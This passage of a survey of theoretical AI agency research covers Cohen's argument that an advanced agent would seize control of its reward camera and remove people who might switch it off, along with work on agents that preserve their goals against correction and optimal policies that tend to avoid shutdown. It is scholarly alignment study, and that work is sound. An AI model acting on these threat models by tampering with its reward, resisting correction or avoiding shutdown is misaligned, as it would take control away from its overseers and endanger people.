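5. Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control of what the camera sees.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

None of these requires unlimited computing power. The first, second and fourth together give the agent a reason to explore, whereas Ring and Orseau had to assume it had already explored. Suppose the agent gives the two hypotheses equal odds, earns 0.5 a step, and must give up one step's reward to test them. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can then raise its reward to 1 a step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain from testing is about 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 250, compared with the 0.5 the agent gives up.

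Cohen gives an example of a test not worth running. The agent thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards, so the test could gain it at most five billionths of a point. Under the universal prior, a hypothesis that takes only 30 more bits to describe is about a billion times less likely. Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program for this reason, since "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes the Earth and a computer running the game. An agent that acts in the wider world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

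Designers could try to teach the agent that tampered rewards don't count, for example by pressing a button whenever someone blocks the camera. But the agent can then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button, a slightly more complicated hypothesis that still fits its observations. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether designers could make this hypothesis complicated enough for the agent to ignore.

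The alarming part of the conclusion comes from the last two assumptions. Once the agent cares about what the camera sees, it has reason to reduce any chance of losing control of the camera. Cohen says the agent would still act to raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, and that people who might switch it off are part of the risk. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

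Cohen does not think the second assumption is inevitable, and he has designed an agent that violates it. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. Cohen and colleagues discuss possible ways to avoid the problem, including agents that maximize only immediate reward, agents that avoid risk and agents that imitate people, and they raise concerns about each.

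### Does training on reward create a desire for it?

Also in 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner rejected the premise that a trained agent plans towards reward. Turner had in mind policy-gradient methods, which use reward to adjust a neural network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. The resulting policy need not represent reward or have it as a goal.

Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Training strengthens whatever helped the robot recognize rubbish and carry it to the bin. Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to clear up rubbish, so the goals it has by then give it a reason to leave the button alone. The current-reward-function agent reasons in much the same way, but its designer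 has to build that reasoning in, whereas Turner expected many trained agents to arrive at it themselves.

Two common arguments for the opposite view did not persuade Turner. One cites theorems showing that certain learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. Those theorems hold only if the agent tries everything often enough, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. The other is that training selects for high reward. But it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward.

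Turner agreed that AIXI would seize control of its reward, since AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but denied that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in the ensuing debate, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Policy-gradient methods are only one family. MC-AIXI-CTW, for instance, plans towards reward by design, predicting its future rewards and searching for the actions that bring the most. Turner suspected that whether reward is the target depends on how much of an agent's computation goes into searching while it acts.

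Cohen's answer applies to any agent that can handle unfamiliar tasks. In the interview with Hear This Idea, he imagines an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what earns reward in the first few rounds of each game and then pursue that. Cohen argues that such an agent is pursuing reward whatever its deeper motive. But it might instead be pursuing the score it could get without cheating. If it never had a chance to cheat during training, it would behave the same way there with either goal, but it would block the camera only if it were pursuing reward itself.

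Turner has since abandoned part of the original argument. In 2022 he assumed that a network would acquire other goals before it had any concept of reward. In 2025 he wrote that language models have already learned about reward from text by the time reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did before, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. Later experiments on trained agents have begun to test this prediction.

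## 2013–2026: Agents that reason about copies and equals

The agents in the tampering arguments mostly had to predict boxes and cameras, but an agent may also have to predict another agent that is predicting it. If each agent bases its choice on a prediction of the other's, neither can finish first, even with unlimited computing power.

In the simplest case, two programs read each other's source code and then play the prisoner's dilemma once. With the earlier payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Neyman's players cooperated because their memories were too small to count the rounds, but here there is only one round.

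In the 1980s, McAfee and Howard each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and a player who switches to a different program gets a payoff of at most 1. But adding one comment to the code of either copy makes both defect. Running the opponent's code to see what it does also fails, because two programs that run each other never stop.

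### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Arithmetic can express this claim because any program can be written as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

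When FairBot plays another FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 determines which happens. Löb's theorem is that if the axioms prove $\Box A\to A$, where $\Box A$ means "there is a proof of $A$", they also prove $A$. So arithmetic can't prove even the harmless-sounding statement "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2" unless it can also prove that 1 = 2.

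Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and $B$ be "the second cooperates with the first". The argument then runs as follows:

1. By the definition of FairBot, $\Box B\to A$ and $\Box A\to B$.
2. So if both statements are provable, both are true: $(\Box A\wedge\Box B)\to(A\wedge B)$.
3. Anyone with a proof of "$A$ and $B$" has a proof of each: $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(\Box A\wedge\Box B)$.
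4. Steps 2 and 3 together give $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove $A\wedge B$. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first found this result. It depends on FairBot needing a proof before it cooperates. If two programs instead defected only when they found a proof that the other defects, then by the same argument both would defect.

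The argument doesn't depend on the text of the programs, so FairBots written in different languages also cooperate. They can also cooperate when they use different axioms, provided these share a sufficient common core.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 4. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot does defect against such a program, but only because there is no proof that the program cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot takes it as an extra axiom for this second proof. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

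### A limit on the search

FairBot defects only if no proof of any length shows that its opponent cooperates, and no program can check every proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) therefore limits the search to proofs of at most $k$ characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such FairBots would do. Most expected each program to wait for the other until its search ran out, and nobody gave the right answer with a valid reason.

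For large enough $k$, they cooperate. Write $\Box_n A$ for "there is a proof of $A$ with at most $n$ characters", and $\vdash$ for "the axioms prove". In place of Löb's theorem, Critch proved that

$$\text{if }\;\vdash\forall k:\ \Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k),\quad\text{then }\;\vdash\forall k>\hat k:\ p(k)$$

for some threshold $\hat k$, provided the limit $f(k)$ grows fast enough. How fast depends on how much longer a proof gets when the system has to write out a check of it. If a check is longer than the original by at most a constant factor, which Critch thinks reasonable for practical theorem provers, $f(k)$ only has to grow faster than $\log k$. For two FairBots, $f(k)$ is $k$ itself, which is far more than enough.

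The logarithm appears because writing the number $k$ takes about $\log k$ symbols. Let $p(k)$ be the statement "two FairBots with limit $k$ cooperate", and let $g(k)$ be a shorter limit that grows faster than $\log k$ but much slower than $k$.

1. Construct a sentence $\psi(k)$ that means "if $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters, then $p(k)$". Logicians have a standard way to make a sentence refer to itself like this.
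2. Suppose $\psi(k)$ has such a proof. The system can also prove that this proof exists, and from the two together it can derive $p(k)$. For large $k$, all of this fits into $k$ characters.
3. A proof of $p(k)$ that fits into $k$ characters makes both FairBots cooperate, so $p(k)$ is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that a short proof of $\psi(k)$ would make $p(k)$ true, and that is exactly what $\psi(k)$ means. They therefore prove $\psi(k)$ for every large $k$ in a text of fixed length. To apply that text to one particular $k$, the system only has to write $k$ down, which takes about $\log_2 k$ digits.
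5. For large $k$, the result is shorter than $g(k)$. So $\psi(k)$ does have a short proof, and by steps 2 and 3 the FairBots cooperate.

If $k$ is $10^{100}$, for example, writing it down takes 333 binary digits, a tiny part of the allowance. Critch proves that the threshold $\hat k$ exists but does not calculate it. Cooperation therefore survives the limit on proofs only if we assume that the limit is above $\hat k$. If $k$ is too small for any proof, both programs defect.

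Critch proved that any two programs, even with different code and different limits on proof length, will cooperate if three conditions hold. Each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, both limits are above a common threshold, and each program is allowed longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. With efficient proof checking, this extra allowance has to grow only slightly faster than the length of the opponent's code.

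However, $k$ limits the length of a proof, not the time needed to find one. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about $5\times10^{147}$ texts of 100 characters, so a program that tries them all is bounded in principle but could not finish in practice.

### Running the opponent

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs are also hard to find when the opponent is a large neural network. They prefer programs that run their opponents. Such programs work even if nobody understands the opponent's code.

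Oesterheld had shown in 2019 how such programs can avoid an endless loop. His version of FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. If two of these programs meet, one may run the other, which may run the first again, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and the others copy it. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the chain has 20 programs on average.

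The drawback is a small risk of exploitation. An opponent that always defects gets 4 points with probability 0.05 and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.15. It would get 3 by always cooperating, so it still has no reason to defect.

With three players, each program has two others to run. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below $\varepsilon$. If the list begins 0.62, 0.30, 0.04, the count is two. The program then runs the others with one or two numbers removed from the front of the list, so their counts are one or zero. A program whose count is zero acts without running anything, so the process stops.

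With a shared list, these programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without the list, they can still do this in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Cooper and colleagues proved that in other games, programs that work by simulation cannot reach some equilibria without the list, although programs that compare source code can.

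### Agents described by numbers

The behaviour of a neural network depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study what happens if such agents respond to each other's parameters. In their simplest model, each player $i$ picks a single number $\theta_i$ between $-B$ and $B$, and cooperates with probability

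$$p_i=\sigma(\theta_i+\gamma\,\theta_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the other player's number and $\gamma$ is the coupling, the strength of the response to it. Both players repeatedly adjust their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff. If they start near zero, they move towards cooperation when $\gamma$ is above

$$\gamma^*=\frac{T+P-R-S}{R+T-P-S}$$

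Here $R$ is each player's payoff when both cooperate, and $P$ is each player's payoff when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 1/3. A player loses 1 point per unit increase in its own probability of cooperating and gains 3 points per unit increase in the other player's. Near zero, the other player responds $\gamma$ times as strongly as the player itself, so cooperating more raises the player's payoff if $3\gamma$ is greater than 1.

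This formula covers only the first steps of learning. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5, $B$ is 5, and both players have reached 5, so that each cooperates almost always and gets about 3 points. If one player then switches to −5, that player cooperates only 8% of the time while the other still cooperates 92% of the time, and the switching player's payoff rises to about 3.7. So both players at first move towards cooperation, but full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues give a separate test for whether full cooperation is an equilibrium, which the same game passes at $\gamma=1$.

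Players in this model cannot choose to ignore each other. At $\gamma=1$, even a player who picks the lowest number against the highest cooperates half the time, whereas in the games between programs, anyone could submit a program that always defects. Todorov and colleagues relax this restriction by letting a small neural network determine the response and training it along with the players' numbers. Training led to high payoffs when the network started with a coupling above the threshold, but it did not reliably produce cooperation when the network started with no sensitivity to either player's number, even though the network could represent cooperation.

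### A world with two AIXIs

All these programs start with knowledge of their opponent's code or parameters. AIXI has to learn about its opponent from experience, and if the opponent is another AIXI, none of its hypotheses is correct. Simply adding AIXI to the hypotheses does not help, because an agent that plans optimally with the longer list usually follows a policy that is not on the list.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma repeated forever. Each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best response to this belief is a policy of the same kind, so each player's hypotheses include what the other does. If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, the best response is no longer among their hypotheses.

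The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a known repeated game eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if they each give some probability to what the others actually do and respond optimally. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by switching strategies alone. For two decades, researchers could satisfy the condition about probability only with small lists of strategies.

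The obstacle appears even in a single round of matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second plays tails, so the first should have played tails, and so on. A halting oracle does not help, because a program that uses one can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that use it.

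### Oracles that toss coins

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a kind of oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question is whether a program $M$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

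That freedom avoids the paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and either answer is allowed.

An agent with two actions can find the better one with a single question. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

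$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are the expected utilities of the two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then asks whether this probability is greater than one half and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. In matching pennies, the first player's question amounts to whether the second is more likely to play heads, and the second's to whether the first is more likely to play tails. The only consistent answers are random ones that make each player choose heads half the time.

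Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. Two such agents therefore both defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even if they are identical, because each considers only the effects of its own action. Two FairBots with far less computing power do better because they cooperate. So the ideal agents defect because of their decision rule, and more computation would not make them cooperate.

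Leike and colleagues used these oracles to restore realizability. Each agent's hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can produce. Some of these programs never halt, and the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. A universal mixture over the environments is then one of them, and a program with the oracle can compute the best policy for any of them, including the mixture. Each agent's hypotheses therefore include any computable game that contains other agents of the same kind.

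The hypotheses cover all computable environments, but only those incomputable ones that programs using this oracle can produce.

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, the contrary program above could calculate the oracle's answer instead of asking for it, and then reliably do the opposite. But Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their procedure lists all questions and, at stage $k$, writes down tentative answers to the first $k$ of them as multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps to check that nothing contradicts the answers before moving to stage $k+1$. If no answers pass the check, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles.

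An agent that uses this oracle is therefore limit computable and, unlike AIXI, does not have to settle for epsilon-optimal choices. Exact ties are not a problem because the oracle may choose between equally good actions at random. Limit computability is the best available result, since no reflective oracle is computable and some are not even limit computable.

### Learning to play against an equal

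An agent can have the truth among its hypotheses and still fail to learn to act well. Leike and colleagues give two players of matching pennies a dogmatic prior, the kind that makes AIXI expect zero reward forever if it deviates from a fixed policy. The players do not know which game they are playing. One always plays heads, and the other repeats heads, heads, tails forever. They win a third and two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither tries because each expects to get no further reward if it deviates.

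Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the players use it, the probability that any given player is within epsilon of its best response goes to 1 in every computable game, even if the players start out unaware of each other.

Optimal Bayesian choices are enough for players who know the game and only have to learn about each other. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues proved that such players satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition in infinitely repeated games. The 2016 paper had stated that this follows from its results, but it did not construct the necessary class of strategies.

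This seems to contradict an argument by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. They add a tiny random number to each payoff in matching pennies, so the two actions almost never have exactly the same value and a rational player no longer randomizes. But if neither player randomizes, at least one must be failing to predict the other or to act on a correct prediction. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their players consider only games that programs with the oracle can produce, which rules out almost all such random numbers. In the remaining games, the oracle can fill in the missing probabilities so that the two values are exactly equal.

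All the players must also use the same oracle, in effect a common source of answers about how everyone will behave. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. With reflective oracles, then, ideal agents can learn to predict their equals, but they need an assumption that AIXI did not need for ordinary computable environments.

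### Predicting one's own actions

Agents that are part of their environment should perhaps predict their own actions along with everything else. The obvious way is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, instead of treating the actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and found that it can fail in a trivial environment.

The environment returns the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1. Ordinary AIXI soon learns this, because "the percept equals the last action" is one of its hypotheses and never makes an error. The joint predictor must also predict the actions. For some action sequences, all of them incomputable, the probability it gives to the correct percept repeatedly falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, no matter how many steps it observes.

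Wyeth and Hutter picked these actions to be as unhelpful as possible. They treat the actions as adversarial because AIXI's real choices are incomputable and so fall outside its own hypotheses. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

They also found a partial remedy. The universal prior leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities of the next symbol to add up to 1 lets the joint predictor learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken. Whether anything similar holds for random environments is an open question.

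Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps two separate mixtures, $\xi$ over environments and $\zeta$ over its own possible policies. After a history $h$, it takes the action

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_{a}V_\xi^{\zeta}(ha)$$

Self-AIXI chooses only its next action, picking the one with the highest expected reward if its later actions follow its own prediction of itself. Ordinary AIXI instead searches through all its possible later actions. The idea comes from practical reinforcement learning, where engineers often train a network to imitate the results of a search that requires a lot of computation, then use the network to guide or replace the search.

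Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but their proof assumes that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers. They gave no example where this is true, but Wyeth and colleagues supplied one using reflective oracles. Catt and colleagues' proof also relies on a technical condition about actions the agent does not take, and Wyeth and colleagues know of no case where anyone has shown that it holds. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

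An example that Wyeth credits to a colleague shows what the condition hides. An agent on an island wants to reach another one. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Say staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it has a 60% chance of choosing to sink, jumping in has an expected value of only 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would in fact swim. AIXI would plan to jump in and then swim.

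### A broken theorem

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together. Like Self-AIXI, it chooses one action at a time. With the oracle, the agent's hypotheses include its own policy, so it avoids the failure of joint AIXI. Whether the agent starts with one joint mixture or two separate ones also makes little difference, because the probabilities they give to any history differ by at most a constant factor.

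This agent can handle the case of the robot at the nuclear disaster site, which ordinary AIXI could not. Because it predicts its own actions, it can learn that they go wrong in rooms with high radiation. In arguing this, Wyeth assumes that the corrupted robot always has some chance of taking any action, and so gathers evidence about all of them.

But an agent that doubts its own future actions may end up stuck on the island. Wyeth tried to show that enough self-trust prevents this. The theorem in the July 2025 post was that an agent in a deterministic environment gets within epsilon of the best possible reward if it is nearly certain what that environment is and nearly certain that it will keep choosing by its own rule.

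Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof replaces the agent's estimate for each later step with the value of the best action available at that step. This is valid only if the agent's estimates are accurate for actions it would not take, and those estimates may be too low.

The island shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will follow its rule, and the rule is to stay. That 99% gives no probability to a jump, so the agent can use only the remaining 1% of its beliefs to estimate what would happen after one, and these may predict that it would sink. It then stays, as it expected to, and never observes anything that contradicts its confidence in itself. Wyeth does not believe the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a special "cooperative" oracle might repair the result. The random actions that Kim and Lee added to Self-AIXI offer another solution, because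 they would eventually make the agent jump.

### Similar agents in one universe

An agent that predicts its own actions can also treat those actions as evidence about agents like itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Meulemans and colleagues build a theory of multi-agent learning on this idea. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include both their own behaviour and everyone else's.

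Suppose such an agent plays the one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself and assigns probability $s$ to the copy making the same choice. It expects $3s$ points if it cooperates and $s+4(1-s)=4-3s$ if it defects, so it cooperates when $s$ is above 2/3. It doesn't need the copy's source code or a proof. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, because the agent considers what its choice is evidence of, as well as what it would cause. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues consider only what their choices cause, so they defect however similar the other player is.

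The universal prior favours this belief in similarity. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under such a prior, the agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment. That may not be enough to make cooperation the better choice, however. At $s=0.6$, the agent still expects 2.2 points from defecting and only 1.8 from cooperating.

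They also proved that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, the agents converge, to within epsilon, to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how much the others resemble it. The theorem does not cover a second kind of equilibrium, which uses the agents' true similarities, so it does not guarantee that agents have judged their similarity correctly.

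Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to include all computable universes and the agents themselves in one set of hypotheses, so no program can compute the universal version of their agent exactly. They see a rough practical counterpart in language models that act as agents, since one network predicts both the model's own actions and the responses to them, and several instances of the same model may interact. But developers usually use that network only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, not to forecast what other agents will do.

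## 2016–2024: Preserving goals and seeking power without perfect rationality

An agent that can predict its own later choices may also be able to change them by rewriting its program or its goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a rational agent would protect its goals. For example, if a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips changed that goal to minimizing them, there would be fewer paperclips, so the change would be a mistake by its original goal. Omohundro also argued that rational agents tend to gather resources, because these help with almost any goal.

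The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea instrumental convergence. Some aims, such as staying in operation, are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so we can expect many agents to adopt them even if we know nothing about those goals. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these aims are forms of power.

These arguments are informal and assume that the agent reliably does what serves its goals. Theorists later proved versions of both claims for ideal agents, then asked what happens when the agent makes mistakes.

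### Three ways to judge a rewritten self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied the claim about goals. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other picks the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. The utility function gives what happens at each step a score between 0 and 1.

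In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and its utility function rewards winning. The interface has a bug that lets the agent replace this function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Agent | Scores future steps with | Expects future actions to come from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have by then | Either its present or its new policy | Sets its utility to 1 |
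| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Has no preference |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its new policy | Leaves its goal alone |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug to get the highest possible score, whatever happens on the board. The ignorant agent thinks it will keep playing the same way whatever it does to its program, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that a player who is always satisfied will lose games, and it still cares about winning when it decides.

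Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is safe only for the realistic agent. If it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would respond badly to some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, switching to that successor has a lower expected utility than keeping the present policy, so an optimal agent never switches. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

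The theorem requires that the agent choose perfectly and know what each modification would do. It also requires that the agent's utility function and beliefs about the world not depend on the modifications themselves, so that nothing outside the agent responds to its code. This last condition fails in the games between programs that read each other's source code. A program that always defects gets 1 point against FairBot, but it could get 3 by rewriting itself as another FairBot before the game.

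Goal preservation can also be unwelcome. A realistic agent will resist correction if its designers got the utility function wrong, like the agent that avoided its user to go on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues add that it may remove any random exploration the designers built in, because exploring usually lowers its expected reward. The theorem does not cover input tampering, so the chess player might still alter the chess program to report false wins.

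### When small errors grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model to study agents with four kinds of small error: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, the wrong discount factor and slightly suboptimal actions. For each kind, they calculated how much utility the agent might lose from step $t$ onward, measured at step $t$ instead of discounted back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.99 and at most 1 unit of utility per step, the agent can lose at most 100 units.

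Suppose the utility function is off by at most 0.01 at every step. The agent may then overrate the policy it picks by as much as 0.01 × 100 = 1 and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so it loses at most 2. Being able to self-modify does not raise this limit, because the agent still chooses perfectly by its own utility function. The theorem about realistic agents therefore applies to it, so it keeps its slightly wrong goal without making it worse.

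The same reasoning applies to agents with wrong beliefs or wrong discounting. Self-modification doesn't make the worst case worse, but the worst case may already be bad. For example, suppose a machine yields 1 unit per step until it breaks. It never breaks if handled carefully, but has a 2% chance of breaking at each step if handled carelessly. An agent that believes the chance is 1% either way is off by only one percentage point in each case, but it sees no reason to be careful. If it is always careless, it can expect about 33 units instead of 100.

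Discounting too steeply can lead to even larger losses. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers getting 1 unit per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards over getting nothing for seven steps and 1 unit per step from then on. If the correct factor is 0.99, the agent has chosen an option worth 6.8 over one worth 93.2.

Errors of choice are different, because they can grow over time. Suppose that at the start, the agent's policy, including every change it will make to itself, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value. Tětek and colleagues proved that its expected loss from step $t$ onward is at most

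$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

and that some agents come within a factor of $\gamma$ of this limit. The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when the agent looks ahead from step 1. The later a disaster comes, the larger it can be without making the original choice look bad.

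For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 0.03 at step 100, 1.5 at step 500 and 11 at step 700. It reaches the ceiling of 100 near step 918. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 instead, the ceiling is 10 and the bound reaches it by step 67.

An agent can actually perform this badly. Suppose one action always yields 1 unit and the other yields 0. The agent hands over to a new policy at each step. The first 917 policies take the better action, and all later ones take the worse action. From then on the agent gets nothing when it could get 1 unit per step, yet the total loss, discounted to step 1, is less than 0.01.

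The bound also averages over what the agent might observe, so a rare observation can bring a large loss much earlier. Suppose an unusual percept has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at step 1. The agent can adopt a successor that always fails after seeing it. If the percept appears, that successor loses nearly everything from step 2, but its expected loss at the start is still below 0.01.

A fixed policy could also produce such a decline, for example by including an instruction to stop working at step 918. The usual guarantee for an agent that cannot rewrite itself rules this out, because it requires the agent to choose an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best at every step. An agent that can replace its own decision procedure may satisfy that requirement now but choose a successor that later violates it.

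### How worried to be about the worst case

The bound from Tětek and colleagues shows that their assumptions allow this kind of decline, not that every agent with small errors will suffer it. They assume that the agent can make any modification it likes and that nobody can step in to correct it. They limit the size of its errors but assume nothing about how likely large ones are. An agent whose mistakes are random and mostly small might do much better, but working that out would take a different analysis.

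The reason for discounting also matters. If the agent's designers care that little about step 918, they have lost only 0.01 by their own standard. But they may have chosen the discount factor because planning far ahead takes too much computation, in which case they care about later steps to which the agent gives almost no weight.

An agent that knew it made mistakes might be more reluctant to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this question open, but point out that the agent could make the same kind of mistake when reasoning about its own fallibility.

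Omohundro's claim that agents will preserve their goals therefore holds for agents with imperfect knowledge, as long as they choose perfectly and evaluate the future realistically. For agents that choose imperfectly, the claim needs an added assumption, such as a guarantee that each successor will choose as accurately as the agent does now.

### Why most goals favour more options

In 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a theorem about an agent that allocates resources among separate regions of its environment. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues studied a wider range of environments. They considered agents that know their environment and follow an optimal policy, and examined what such policies have in common across many different reward functions.

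Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads through a corridor to a single end state, A. The right branch leads through another corridor to a choice of three end states, B, C and D. Once the agent reaches an end state, it stays there and receives that state's reward at every step. If it cares about its long-run average reward, it heads for whichever of the four has the highest reward.

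The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 18 of them the 4 is on the right, so the agent goes right in three quarters of cases. The probability of going right is also three quarters if each end state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to any reward function, so the rewards need not be random. If the right branch contains a copy of everything on the left, then at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favour right as favour left. The proof pairs each arrangement that favours left with one that favours right. Whenever A has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of A and B gives an arrangement in which going right is best.

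They define an agent's power in a state as the average value it could achieve from there across many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V_R^*$ is the highest achievable total of discounted rewards under the reward function $R$. The formula leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control, and rescales the rest to the size of a single step's reward. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent cares about the long run, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The right corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

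Being shut down is like going left, because it leaves the agent in one state for good. In Pac-Man, for example, being eaten by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while surviving leaves thousands of possibilities open. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents with long horizons tend to avoid shutdown in many environments.

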